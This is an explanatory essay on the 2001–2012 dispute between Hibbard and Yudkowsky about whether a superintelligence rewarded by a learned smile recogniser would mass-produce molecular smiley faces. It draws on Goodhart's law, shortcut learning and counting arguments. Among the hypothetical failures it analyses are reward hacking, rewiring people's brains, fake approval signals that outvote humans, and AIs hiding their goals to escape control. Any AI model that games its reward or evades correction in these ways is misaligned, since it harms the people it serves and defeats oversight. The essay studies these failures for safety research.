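# Could a Superintelligence Trained on Human Smiles Be Fooled by Tiny Molecular Smiley Faces?

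## The 2001 proposal, the objection and the terms of the dispute

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make very intelligent machines safe. Engineers would train a simple machine to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more powerful machines as their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces if it had these values. Hibbard answered that no machine so capable would mistake a smiley face for a happy person. They disagreed about whether a learned measure of happiness still measures happiness once a far more capable machine tries to score well on it.

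### The 2001 design

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, set out the idea in a three-page column in the periodical *Computer Graphics*, in a slot that normally dealt with visualisation. He began by rejecting rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm people, but Hibbard thought all such laws ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Learning, on the other hand, already depends on values. In animals, eating or avoiding pain strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. So he wanted designers to choose what a machine values and let its behaviour follow from that. The steps are these:

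1. Engineers build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire the result of this learning into more complex machines as innate emotional values.
3. The complex machines learn how to behave. Human happiness reinforces what they do, and human unhappiness discourages it.
4. The machines also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict the prices of securities, and these predictions serve as values too. Hibbard would add predictions of health and wealth.

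Hibbard saw some of the ways this could go wrong. The deaths of unhappy people might reinforce the behaviour of a machine that maximised average happiness, so he warned against reducing its values to a single number and offered a mother's love for each of her children as the model. He also wanted the machines to have no values in their own interest. The column doesn't give an algorithm. Hibbard later described it, fairly, as a mainly political piece containing an informal technical idea, so both men had to supply many of the details themselves when they argued about what the design would do.

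The most important detail in the first two steps is that the part that judges happiness comes from an earlier, simpler machine and then stays fixed while everything around it grows more capable. Hibbard moved away from this in a 2004 paper, where he proposed that the recognition of happiness should keep learning, reinforced by people's agreement, while a separate process learned how to act.

Yudkowsky objected that examples of smiling people do not settle whether a tiny picture of a smiley face also counts as a smile, and that a machine with mastery over matter could make such pictures in enormous numbers. Hibbard replied in an email of 5 June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition more accurate than a human's, which "will certainly not be fooled".

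### How the argument unfolded

The dispute began on mailing lists, where Hibbard posted a *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on 9 May 2003. SIAI was Yudkowsky's institute. Much of the critique concerned politics, particularly whether governments should regulate AI. Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that a government could enforce. Hibbard's draft regulation of 29 May covered any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed should be 10^15 operations per second. The machine's only initial reinforcement value would have to be "human happiness", and an algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would determine what counted as happiness.

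Yudkowsky answered the same day that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this rule too. The mannequins were an earlier version of the smiley-face example. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with things like family life, food and freedom, and would plan accordingly.

Three years later Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. In one of them he quoted the 2001 column as an example of technical failure and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard wrote to object on 5 June 2006, and the two exchanged five emails in ten days. In his first reply, on 6 June, Yudkowsky said he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and most of those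 who had made similar proposals had done so in conversation or by email. On 7 June Hibbard disowned hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to criticise the 2004 design instead. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs and kept the older quotation, with a footnote.

The chapter, Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), came out with Oxford University Press. In the same year he returned to the quarrel in an essay, *Magical Categories*, which quotes both sides and argues his own at greater length. His 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* cited the exchange again. A much shorter version appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence under the title *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. (Its reference list dates Hibbard's message to 2004, which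 is a slip: the emails carry dates in June 2006.)

Yudkowsky's 2012 chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, discussed the same scenario. In a published comment, Colin Allen complained that the chapter assumes a superhuman machine without explaining how anyone would build one.

In September 2012 Hibbard published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, in which he conceded that his 2001 idea was mistaken because the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument and called it moot. That December he received a prize from the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, for a newer paper on AI safety, according to the Space Science and Engineering Center's *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (2012).

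### The recogniser and the planner

The argument is easier to follow if the machine is split into two parts. The *recogniser* is the learned component that scores how strongly a situation counts as human happiness, or as a smile. The *planner* chooses actions, here by looking for those the recogniser will score highly. Neither man used these names, but Hibbard (2006) made nearly the same distinction in *Reply to AIRisk* when he described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. "Smile" is a simplification, because Hibbard's list also included voices and body language. Yudkowsky's example narrowed the discussion to faces.

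Engineers usually build a recogniser by *supervised learning*. They collect examples, label each one "smile" or "not a smile", and adjust a program until its outputs match the labels. They hope that it will then label new pictures correctly. But many rules fit any finite set of examples. "A living person's mouth, turned up at the corners" and "an upward curve beneath two dots" might agree on every photograph in a collection. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it arrive at one such rule rather than another.

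Hibbard used "supervised" more loosely. In his email of 15 June 2006, he explained that he meant only that the reinforcement came from outside trainers, and that he had no particular algorithm in mind. He attributed the phrase to his 2001 article, but it appears in the 2003 draft regulation, not the article.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. In Hibbard's design, the recogniser supplies the number. If the machine tells a joke and people smile, the number goes up and the machine tells more jokes.

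A very simple learner of this kind only repeats what has worked before. Hibbard had something stronger in mind: in 2003 he called a simulation model of the world, which predicts the long-term effects of behaviour, the essence of intelligence. A machine with such a model can evaluate an action that it has never tried, by predicting the outcome and passing the prediction to the recogniser. Write R(s) for the score that the recogniser gives to a situation s. The planner then picks

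a* = the action a for which the expected value of R(s), given a, is highest.

Happiness does not appear in that expression. It affects the choice only to the extent that R tracks it. (Reinforcement does not guarantee a planner of this sort, since a trained system might simply keep the habits that once earned it high scores. The smiley-face scenario assumes a planner.)

The score is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It stands in for smiles, which in turn stand in for happiness. A molecular smiley face would exploit the gap between the score and real smiles. Forcing a smile onto an unhappy person's face would exploit the gap between smiles and happiness, since the smile is real and the recogniser makes no error in scoring it as one. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to become a less accurate measure of its target once someone optimises it.

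One reason a recogniser that works well in the laboratory might fail later is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets. Engineers who collect photographs of smiles and frowns will not include molecular smiley faces, because nobody has made any. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). At first the AI makes existing people smile, and the method seems to work. The AI turns to smiley faces only when it is clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology. Unusually, the machine in this case causes the shift itself, by gaining the power to make new things.

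The other idea is *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how widely a machine searches for high-scoring options. Suppose that one in every million things a machine could make is a non-smile that outscores all real smiles. A planner that considers a hundred options at random has about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding one. A planner that considers ten million is almost certain to find one, and will choose it because it has the highest score. The recogniser and its error rate on randomly chosen options are the same in both cases. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone designs, or a search finds, to make a recogniser go wrong. The tiny smiley face would be an adversarial example that the planner then manufactures in bulk.

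### Three meanings of "fooled"

Hibbard said that the machine would not be fooled. That could deny any of three things:

- The recogniser gives a high score to something that is not a smile. This is a fault in one component, and it leaves open what the rest of the machine knows.
- The planner is mistaken about what is in front of it. It takes a heap of molecules for a crowd of cheerful people.
- The planner knows exactly what it is making, and makes it because the score is high.

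A planner of the last kind is not deceived about anything. It could understand molecular smiley faces perfectly and still produce them, provided that the recogniser scores them highly. Similarly, someone who puts artificial sweetener in their coffee knows that it isn't sugar but uses it because it tastes sweet, and learning chemistry would not change the taste.

Much of the dispute depends on which of these is meant, and the two men often had different ones in mind. Read literally, Hibbard's sentence of 5 June 2006 is about the recogniser, since he wrote that the hard-wired recognition "will certainly not be fooled". His *Reply to AIRisk* is instead about a mistaken planner. In it he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

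In his email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces. But he separated *discrimination*, detecting that two things differ, from *classification*, deciding which things fall under a concept such as "smile", and he denied that skill at the first guarantees the classification people want. His scenario combines a faulty recogniser with a planner that is not mistaken about what it is making, and the two are consistent.

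Hibbard's charge can still succeed, but it needs the extra premise that what the planner understands about smiley faces also reaches the recogniser and corrects its scores. He had a reason to expect this in the 2004 design, in which the recogniser keeps learning from people. It is much harder to see how it would happen in the 2001 design, where engineers finalise the recogniser before the more intelligent machine exists.

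## Hibbard's case that a superintelligence could not be fooled

Hibbard answered a version of the smiley-face objection in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), the year before the 2006 emails. Some online critics expected a machine that valued expressions of happiness to make huge numbers of smiling dolls. He replied that this assumed people recognise happy humans more accurately than a superintelligence would, which he considered absurd.

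The idea that a superintelligence could mistake tiny molecular smiley faces for human smiles sounds absurd. A small child can tell a doll from a person, and a machine that can rebuild matter on a galactic scale has presumably solved harder problems than that.

### Intelligence or friendliness

In 2006 Hibbard sharpened this argument, saying that Yudkowsky was contradicting himself because a machine able to take over the galaxy must be able to tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces. He added that even feed-forward neural networks, a simple kind in which signals run only from input to output, can learn the difference. Face-recognition systems were already identifying individuals in surveillance video.

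In his email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must lead to a failure of intelligence, or whether it can succeed at intelligence and then fail at friendliness. Yudkowsky had told a story about an army neural network that learned to detect cloudy weather instead of the tanks its makers wanted it to detect. Hibbard called that a failure of intelligence and argued that a machine that fails in this way would not conquer anything. He complained that the machine in the smiley-face scenario succeeds at intelligence in general but fails absurdly in the one part that recognises people.

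This demand was fair, because a stupid program's mistake doesn't by itself show that a superintelligence would make the same one. Hibbard also used the term "reinforcement learning" very broadly. He included evolution, since survival reinforces mutations, and science, since successful predictions reinforce theories. His most important example was the human brain. Any objection to reinforcement learning in general would therefore have to apply to brains, which recognise smiles perfectly well.

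Yudkowsky said he was talking about friendliness, though he also doubted that reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence. Hibbard replied that if the machine isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat, and nobody needs to worry about its friendliness. That is a good reply to the doubt, but it doesn't answer the claim about friendliness. A machine might do well at everything people would test as intelligence while its recogniser draws the boundary of "smile" somewhere unexpected. This is a failure of intelligence only if we judge the recogniser by how well it agrees with people. In his first reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky said he had made this mistake himself for some years, measuring stupidity by distance from the outcome he wanted. He thought a galaxy-sized network trained on the same tank photographs would have given the same result.

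### The consensus argument

Hibbard made his better argument on 15 June, in answer to Yudkowsky's claim that a set of examples does not determine how a machine will classify new things. Hibbard pointed out that people face this problem too and mostly solve it, agreeing about classifications well enough to understand one another. He then gave two reasons to expect the same of a superintelligence.

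Hibbard's first argument is that humans and the machine are both reinforcement learners, so the machine should classify within the range of human opinion. This doesn't follow, because people also share bodies, needs and much of their upbringing, any of which might explain why they agree. Hibbard also counts evolution as a reinforcement learner, but evolution doesn't form opinions about what counts as a smile.

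The second reason is much stronger. If the machine is rewarded for classifying things as people do, a sufficiently intelligent learner will come to agree with them. It will differ from some people on borderline cases, as people differ from each other, but it will follow the consensus where there is one. Practically everybody agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human. Hibbard (2008) repeated the proposal in a journal article, *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, and wrote that the machines would have to keep relearning their classifications because new technology would change what people are like.

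This is Hibbard's strongest point because it explains how the machine could avoid the mistake without anyone having to think of smiley faces in advance. If the original photographs included none, the machine can show people a design for one and ask whether it counts as a human smile.

One difficulty is that people can only judge the cases they are shown, so the recogniser has to predict their verdict on all the others, and the planner will tend to choose cases where the prediction is too favourable. Another is that agreement has to reach the machine as some kind of signal. Yudkowsky replaced the smiley faces with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" and asked what would stop the machine from counting those as agreement.

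Hibbard could say that there is a consensus about this too, since nobody thinks a speaker is a person. But the 2004 design, which he quoted in his first email, takes agreement from "the currently recognized set of humans", so the recogniser helps determine who can correct it. This is harmless while the set contains only people, because they will reject a bad candidate. If enough speakers are ever recognised as human, they will outvote the people.

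### The baby and its mother

Hibbard's argument, which he first made on Mother's Day, 11 May 2003, is about how values develop. Babies love their mothers because of simple things like warmth, milk and smiles. As a baby's mind grows, it builds a model of its mother and her surroundings, and the simple values connect to a rich set of values about her. He expected any truly intelligent AI to start with simple measures of happiness and develop them in the same way into an understanding of what makes people happy in the long run.

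The model is meant to solve the *credit assignment problem*, the reinforcement-learning term for working out which earlier action led to a later reward. Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* had explained that years may pass between a kind act and the friendship that results, but a mind can simulate the two close together and learn from the simulation. Intelligent machines would simulate human social life in detail for this purpose. In Hibbard's view, a machine that pursued only the most immediate smile would be a stimulus-response loop and hardly intelligent.

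When Yudkowsky brought up the micromachined mannequins, Hibbard used his own marriage as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and he called this "a simple, grounded value". Yet his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The problem with this example is that a good tape recording reproduces the sound. If Hibbard valued only the sound, the doll and the tape would satisfy him. He hates the idea because he values his wife. He would presumably agree, and say that he came to value her through the elaboration of simple values.

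But a simple value can become "connected" to other things in two ways. A planner might promote family life and freedom because it has learned that they cause smiles, or it might come to value them for their own sake. A world model gives the planner the first kind of connection. The planner still picks whatever action it expects to score highest, so it will drop family life once it finds an easier way to get high scores. People do form connections of the second kind, so something in human development must produce them. Hibbard didn't say what it is or how engineers would build it into a machine.

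Making the machine give more weight to the long term doesn't help either, because a molecular smiley face may last a very long time. Hibbard proposed this as a remedy for machines that pander to immediate pleasure.

### The six conditions

Hibbard thought critics should attack a strong version of his idea, because a failure in a weak version shows only that the critic needed a weak version to make the idea fail. On 7 June he listed six things critics should assume about the superintelligence. He gave the purpose of some in the list and explained others in his papers and later emails.

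1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning as humans change. This is meant to block dolls and smiley faces, and also a recogniser that goes out of date when people alter their bodies or become superintelligences themselves. Hibbard later accepted Yudkowsky's wording, "classify in the same way humans do", as an improvement.
2. It gives dead people the lowest possible happiness score, so that it gains nothing by killing the unhappy.
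3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce the number of people.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. This directs its efforts to those who need help, and is meant to prevent a majority from being happy at a minority's expense.
5. It models every human and what makes each of them happy in the long term. This is meant to block shortcuts such as drugs.
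6. It models how people interact and how this affects their happiness. Hibbard gave no separate purpose for this one, but presumably it would stop the machine from pleasing one person by making another miserable.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, thought the whole list of conditions failed at once because the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered with conditions 1, 5 and 6. Most people would not say that someone in that state was satisfied with life, and the machine would share their view, so he asked why it would do something that Powell could see people wouldn't want. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would aim only to make them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say and how they live are part of how they express their emotions.

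Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That is a bit hasty, because some of the conditions affect the smiley-face scenario even if the recogniser is faulty. Averaging doesn't help, though. If eight billion people have an average happiness of 6 out of 10, adding eight trillion smiley faces that the recogniser counts as people with a happiness of 10 raises the average to almost 10.

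A strict version of condition 4 would remove the motive for mass-producing happy faces. Hibbard had proposed such a version in 2005, when he said machines should maximise the happiness of the *least* happy people, a principle he took from the philosopher John Rawls. Under that rule a trillion extra happy faces are worth nothing, because the least happy person is no better off. But the rule clashes with condition 2, because once one person dies, the lowest score stays at the bottom of the scale whatever the machine does. Hibbard had noticed a similar problem with people whom nothing could console, and hoped that a superintelligence would leave nobody in that state. The milder weighting in the 2006 list avoids the clash, but under an average it makes the extra faces worth adding again.

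That leaves only condition 1, which requires the recogniser to classify as people do, to rule out the smiley faces. Yudkowsky objected that engineers would not know how to get such a recogniser. Someone who assumes condition 1 has already given up that objection, though they can still look for other failures, as Powell did.

### Legg's version

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, defended part of Hibbard's position in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He thought wiring an AI to maximise happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to reflect what its designers meant, but he agreed with Hibbard about intelligence.

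Legg thought that perhaps *the* key to intelligence is the ability to form reliable deep abstractions, meaning concepts that capture the pattern behind many particular observations. He pointed to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs able to reproduce the data so far. A short program has to exploit whatever regularities the data contain. He also thought that any intelligent machine must be able to form deep abstractions, because by his own measure it must succeed in a wide range of environments, and it can't do that without them. In his view, a superintelligence might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but it wouldn't do so because it had mistaken smiling faces for happy people.

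Yudkowsky replied that the issue was classification, and gave the example of someone with half their face burned off. A superintelligence would know that this person's smile was unusual, but knowing this doesn't settle whether it counts as a smile. There is also no single correct abstraction to find. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good, and each description groups it with different objects. He added that if the machine did distinguish smiling faces from happiness, this would count against Hibbard's plan, because smiling faces, rather than happiness, would reinforce its behaviour.

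Another commenter took Legg's side, arguing that a machine stupid enough to make this mistake would fail in many other ways long before it could tile the universe. This argument is convincing for mistakes about how the world works. A planner that overestimates the strength of steel will see its bridges collapse and can learn from that. But if the recogniser scores a smiley face as a smile, the planner gets the high score it predicted and sees no failure to learn from, so this mistake could survive in a machine that had corrected all the others.

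By 2023 Legg was treating the choice of a machine's values as separate from its ability to understand ethics. In a short talk, *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) said that a safe machine needs a good model of the world, reliable reasoning and a clear specification of the values it should follow. In his view, people still have to tell the machine which ethics to follow, but this "isn't too hard" for fairly normal human values, because designers would be pointing at something already in the machine's model of the world. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel raised the old worry that a system will care about the wrong effects, however well it can predict them. Legg agreed that designers have to communicate the right values to it.

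### How capable is the recogniser?

These arguments rule out only one of the three meanings of "fooled", the mistaken planner, which Yudkowsky didn't believe in either. To rule out a faulty recogniser, or a planner that knowingly exploits one, Hibbard needed the recogniser to be as capable as the planner, or at least capable enough to withstand the planner's search. He had three ways to meet this requirement.

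Hibbard's first claim, made on 5 June, was that the builders of a superintelligence could also build better-than-human recognition. He may be right, but the 2001 design gets its recogniser from much simpler machines. A recogniser that is accurate on the cases people think to test may still fail on the strange ones that a planner finds.

At other times he treated the recogniser as intelligent because it was part of an intelligent system. But part of an intelligent system need not be intelligent itself. A firm with brilliant salespeople can still have a crude formula for their bonuses. Their cleverness doesn't improve the formula, and the cleverest of them will be the first to see how to exploit it.

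Hibbard's best argument uses his 2004 relearning design, but it depends heavily on when corrections arrive. In his 6 June reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky warned that they would come too late, because by the time the AI can make molecular smiley faces, the faces will outnumber people's frowns. Hibbard could answer that a machine will be able to imagine such things before it can build them, and could ask about them then. That would work if the machine does ask and accepts the answer. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore questioned whether a machine that went ahead anyway would deserve to be called intelligent.

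Hibbard still argued from capability in 2012. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he held that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, agreed that such a machine would have the ability but said this doesn't imply the motivation. Hibbard admitted he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem, and attributed their disagreement about the size of the danger to different intuitions.

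## Yudkowsky's case that examples do not fix what counts as a smile

Muehlhauser located the danger in the machine's motivation. Yudkowsky's argument, set out most fully in *Magical Categories*, starts earlier, with the pictures that engineers use to train the recogniser. It doesn't require the machine to be stupid about anything. A computer can tell two pictures apart by checking whether their pixels match, but to classify one of them as a smile it needs a rule that the picture doesn't contain.

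### Two ways to sort the same pictures

Suppose engineers train a recogniser on eleven labelled pictures. Later, as part of a superintelligence, it has to classify eleven new ones. With the items grouped by kind, Yudkowsky's example looks like this:

| | Smiles | Not smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 3 smiles | 4 frowns, 2 cats, 1 boat, 1 car |
| New items, as people would sort them | 1 smile | 2 frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories, 2 molecular smiley faces |
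| New items, sorted another way | 1 smile, 2 molecular smiley faces | 2 frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories |

Both sortings agree with every training label, as does every other way of sorting the new items. Each of the 11 new items could go in either column, so there are 2^11 = 2,048 possible sortings in total. People prefer the first sorting because they already know what they want the machine to do.

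An earlier version, which Yudkowsky sent to Hibbard on 12 June 2006, used dogs instead of frowns. The rule "any human face" would have fitted those labels as well as "smile" did. Frowns rule out "any human face", and a molecular smiley face labelled "not a smile" would likewise rule out the rule that worried Yudkowsky.

The young machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so, as Yudkowsky had told Hibbard a few days earlier, nobody corrects it about them. Anyone who has read the exchange could now draw some, label them and add them to the training examples, but somebody has to think of each case first. The essay mentions two more, a very realistic tiny sculpture of a face and a tiny agent with its happiness counter set to a googolplex. A superintelligence could presumably invent others that nobody has listed. Yudkowsky thought the problem might have a deep solution, but he didn't think engineers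 could patch it case by case.

A benchmark called HappyFaces tests real programs on a version of this example. Its labelled photographs show smiling people with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "SAD". The program also gets unlabelled photographs, in some of which the face and the word don't match. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* explains that the program should work out both rules, one based on the face and one on the word, and then ask a person which to use. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described the danger of not asking in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). In his toy example, a machine gets its reward from pictures of this kind and then gains the ability to change the text. Asking is a good idea, but the program won't know to ask until it has seen or imagined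 a picture on which the rules give different answers.

### Counting the concepts

Yudkowsky supported the example with a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept, for this purpose, is any way of dividing those images into smiles and non-smiles. Each image can be in either group, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

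Two binary pixels can form four images, and there are 2^4 = 16 possible concepts of a smile, each a different way to divide those images into smiles and non-smiles. After one image is labeled, eight concepts still fit. After three are labeled, two still fit, and they classify the fourth image in opposite ways. For full-size images, 2^(2^65,536 − n) concepts remain after n different images are labeled, and any unlabeled image is a smile under exactly half of them.

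Labels alone therefore can't pick out one concept unless they cover every possible image. Yudkowsky concluded that supervised learning depends almost entirely on inductive bias, and he was right. But the counting argument applies equally to ordinary smiles. Half of the concepts that fit the training labels would reject a new photograph of a smiling child, yet recognisers classify such photographs quite well. To show that molecular smiley faces are a special danger, Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that a learner's bias would lead it to classify the child's photograph as people do, but not the smiley face.

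### A category that depends on what people want

Yudkowsky argued that "smile" is an *unnatural category* when Hibbard uses it to say what a superintelligence should produce. People draw its boundary according to what they value, and differently for different purposes. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint, but the same person wouldn't want a superintelligence to fill the galaxy with copies of her.

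Yudkowsky's other example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman in Florida whose family fought in court over whether doctors should keep her alive. He imagined training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from Ancient Greece and then asking it whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in Ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how the pictures were labelled, and the AI couldn't learn them from the labels.

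The Schiavo case is much harder than the smiley face because people disagreed bitterly about it. They agree about the smiley face, so a learner that knew a lot about people could predict their answer. Hibbard could also have specified a smile on a *living person*, which excludes both paint and molecules. But the Schiavo case showed that "living person" can be hard to apply, and a machine able to build bodies and brains could produce even stranger cases. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing about those cases than about the smiley face that made it famous.

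He accused Hibbard of two fallacies. The first is underestimating the complexity of concepts that people have shaped to serve their values. The moral judgement goes on in the background, so the answer just seems obvious, and people don't notice how much a machine would have to learn to reach it. The second is *anthropomorphic optimism*. Hibbard looks for plans that he would like himself, and counting molecular smiley faces as smiles is such a bad plan by his standards that he can't believe a superintelligence would adopt it. Yudkowsky used the term "magical categories" for simple words that people expect to carry everything they want from an AI. (He thought that even a perfect concept of a smile would lead to disaster, for a separate reason.)

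The first charge is fair to the 2001 column, which doesn't discuss borderline cases, but the second is less fair to Hibbard's later proposal to reward the machine for agreeing with people.

### The tank story and some real cases

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is the army tank story, which Hibbard had called a failure of intelligence. In the full version, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network classifies all of these correctly, as well as another 100 photographs that the researchers had kept back. But in the Pentagon's own tests, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

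The extra 100 photographs couldn't reveal the mistake, because they had the same connection between tanks and clouds. Writing to Hibbard, Yudkowsky also imagined that the researchers had wanted a weather detector and had used the same photographs and labels with a slightly different learning method. If the network had then learned to detect tanks, they would have thought *that* was stupid.

The tank story is probably false. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found an original source. Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, searched for one and reported the results in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or a fault in developing the film. The version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992 reverses the weather, with the tanks in sunshine.

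Branwen thinks the story grew out of a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that could detect tanks in pictures, where he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right. The talk may have been about a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, which worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their method also removed overall brightness from the images, so it probably couldn't have made the mistake in the story.

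But similar mistakes do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has admitted with embarrassment that he made the same one in a project on recognising insects. Student workers photographed 54 classes of insect in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in patterns that differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the parts of each picture it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects.

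In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained recognisers on pictures of faces with a watermark that tended to go with one of the labels. They then used a program to find a small, realistic change that would switch the recogniser's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". In one of their illustrations, the program changes the mouth so that the person smiles. In another, it leaves the mouth alone and makes the watermark more opaque, and the answer still switches. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Delzer and Bender planted the watermark themselves, so the example doesn't show how often recognisers learn such shortcuts by accident.

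The same can happen with text. One experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used restaurant reviews filtered so that all the positive ones mentioned ambiance and none of the negative ones did. All 4,038 training examples therefore fitted both "this review is positive" and "this review mentions ambiance", and the model learned the rule about ambiance.

Branwen cites a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros that shows how much damage this can do in practice. The accuracy of a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57 to 36 per cent on another. The drop was big, but the program had clearly learned something about cars. Branwen also thinks a modern network would be unlikely to make the mistake in the tank story, because engineers often vary the brightness of training pictures at random and usually start with a network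 that has already learned from a huge and varied collection.

These precautions work by giving the learner information that the labels don't contain, as Yudkowsky said somebody would have to. The brightness trick works because engineers already know that brightness is irrelevant. Delzer and Bender tested a method that needs less foresight. The program that alters pictures shows the results to a teacher, who may be a human expert. If the teacher says that a face with a stronger watermark still isn't smiling, the picture goes into the training set with that label. This was the most consistently effective of the methods they compared, and it somewhat resembles Hibbard's idea of a machine that keeps checking its classifications with people. But the program has to keep its changes small and realistic, because otherwise the teacher learns little about what the recogniser has learned, so it would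 be unlikely to turn a photograph of a person into a molecular smiley face.

### Whether the count predicts anything

A *counting argument* concludes that the outcome will probably be bad because most of the possibilities are bad. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) adds the usual proviso that there must be no strong reason to expect one of the good ones. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked such arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the AI Optimists blog. They were responding to the fear that AIs will pretend to share human goals while planning to escape control, but their objection applies equally to a count of concepts.

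Belrose and Pope began with a parody argument for a false conclusion, that training should almost always produce networks that fail on new data. The parody is that a network that generalises must answer new questions correctly, while one that has only memorised its training data can answer them in any way, so there are far more ways to memorise than to generalise. They used addition to show how misleading this kind of counting is. Researchers trained a network on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits. It learned to add pairs it hadn't seen, although almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers get nearly everything else wrong.

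Neural networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect in training but scored under 53 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent. The bad solutions are often quite close to the good one, but ordinary training misses them.

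Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a similar complaint in a comment on *Magical Categories*. He thought Yudkowsky relied implicitly on the number of possible concepts and was too pessimistic about inductive bias. He noted that a language model gives the right answer about molecular smiley faces. Turner also thought one of the essay's examples now counted against Yudkowsky, who had mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Networks trained on records of games can now play chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates positions with a neural network.

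Yudkowsky has a good defence against part of this criticism, because he never claimed that a network picks its concept at random. He used the count to show that labels alone don't determine which concept a network learns and that its inductive bias does, and Belrose and Pope would agree. They disagree with him about whether that bias favours the concept people intend. The essay is weak on this point because its only evidence that the bias will fail is a legend about tanks and a comparison with chess that later programs made out of date.

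Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended counting in the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay. He argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A simple rule takes few bits to specify and leaves the other bits free to vary, so it turns up in a larger share of possible settings than a complicated rule does. If you count settings of the network rather than concepts, the count favours networks that learn to add. Byrnes is right that this defends counting against the parody, but the argument now depends entirely on an assumption about which rules are simple for a network, and finding that out requires studying networks.

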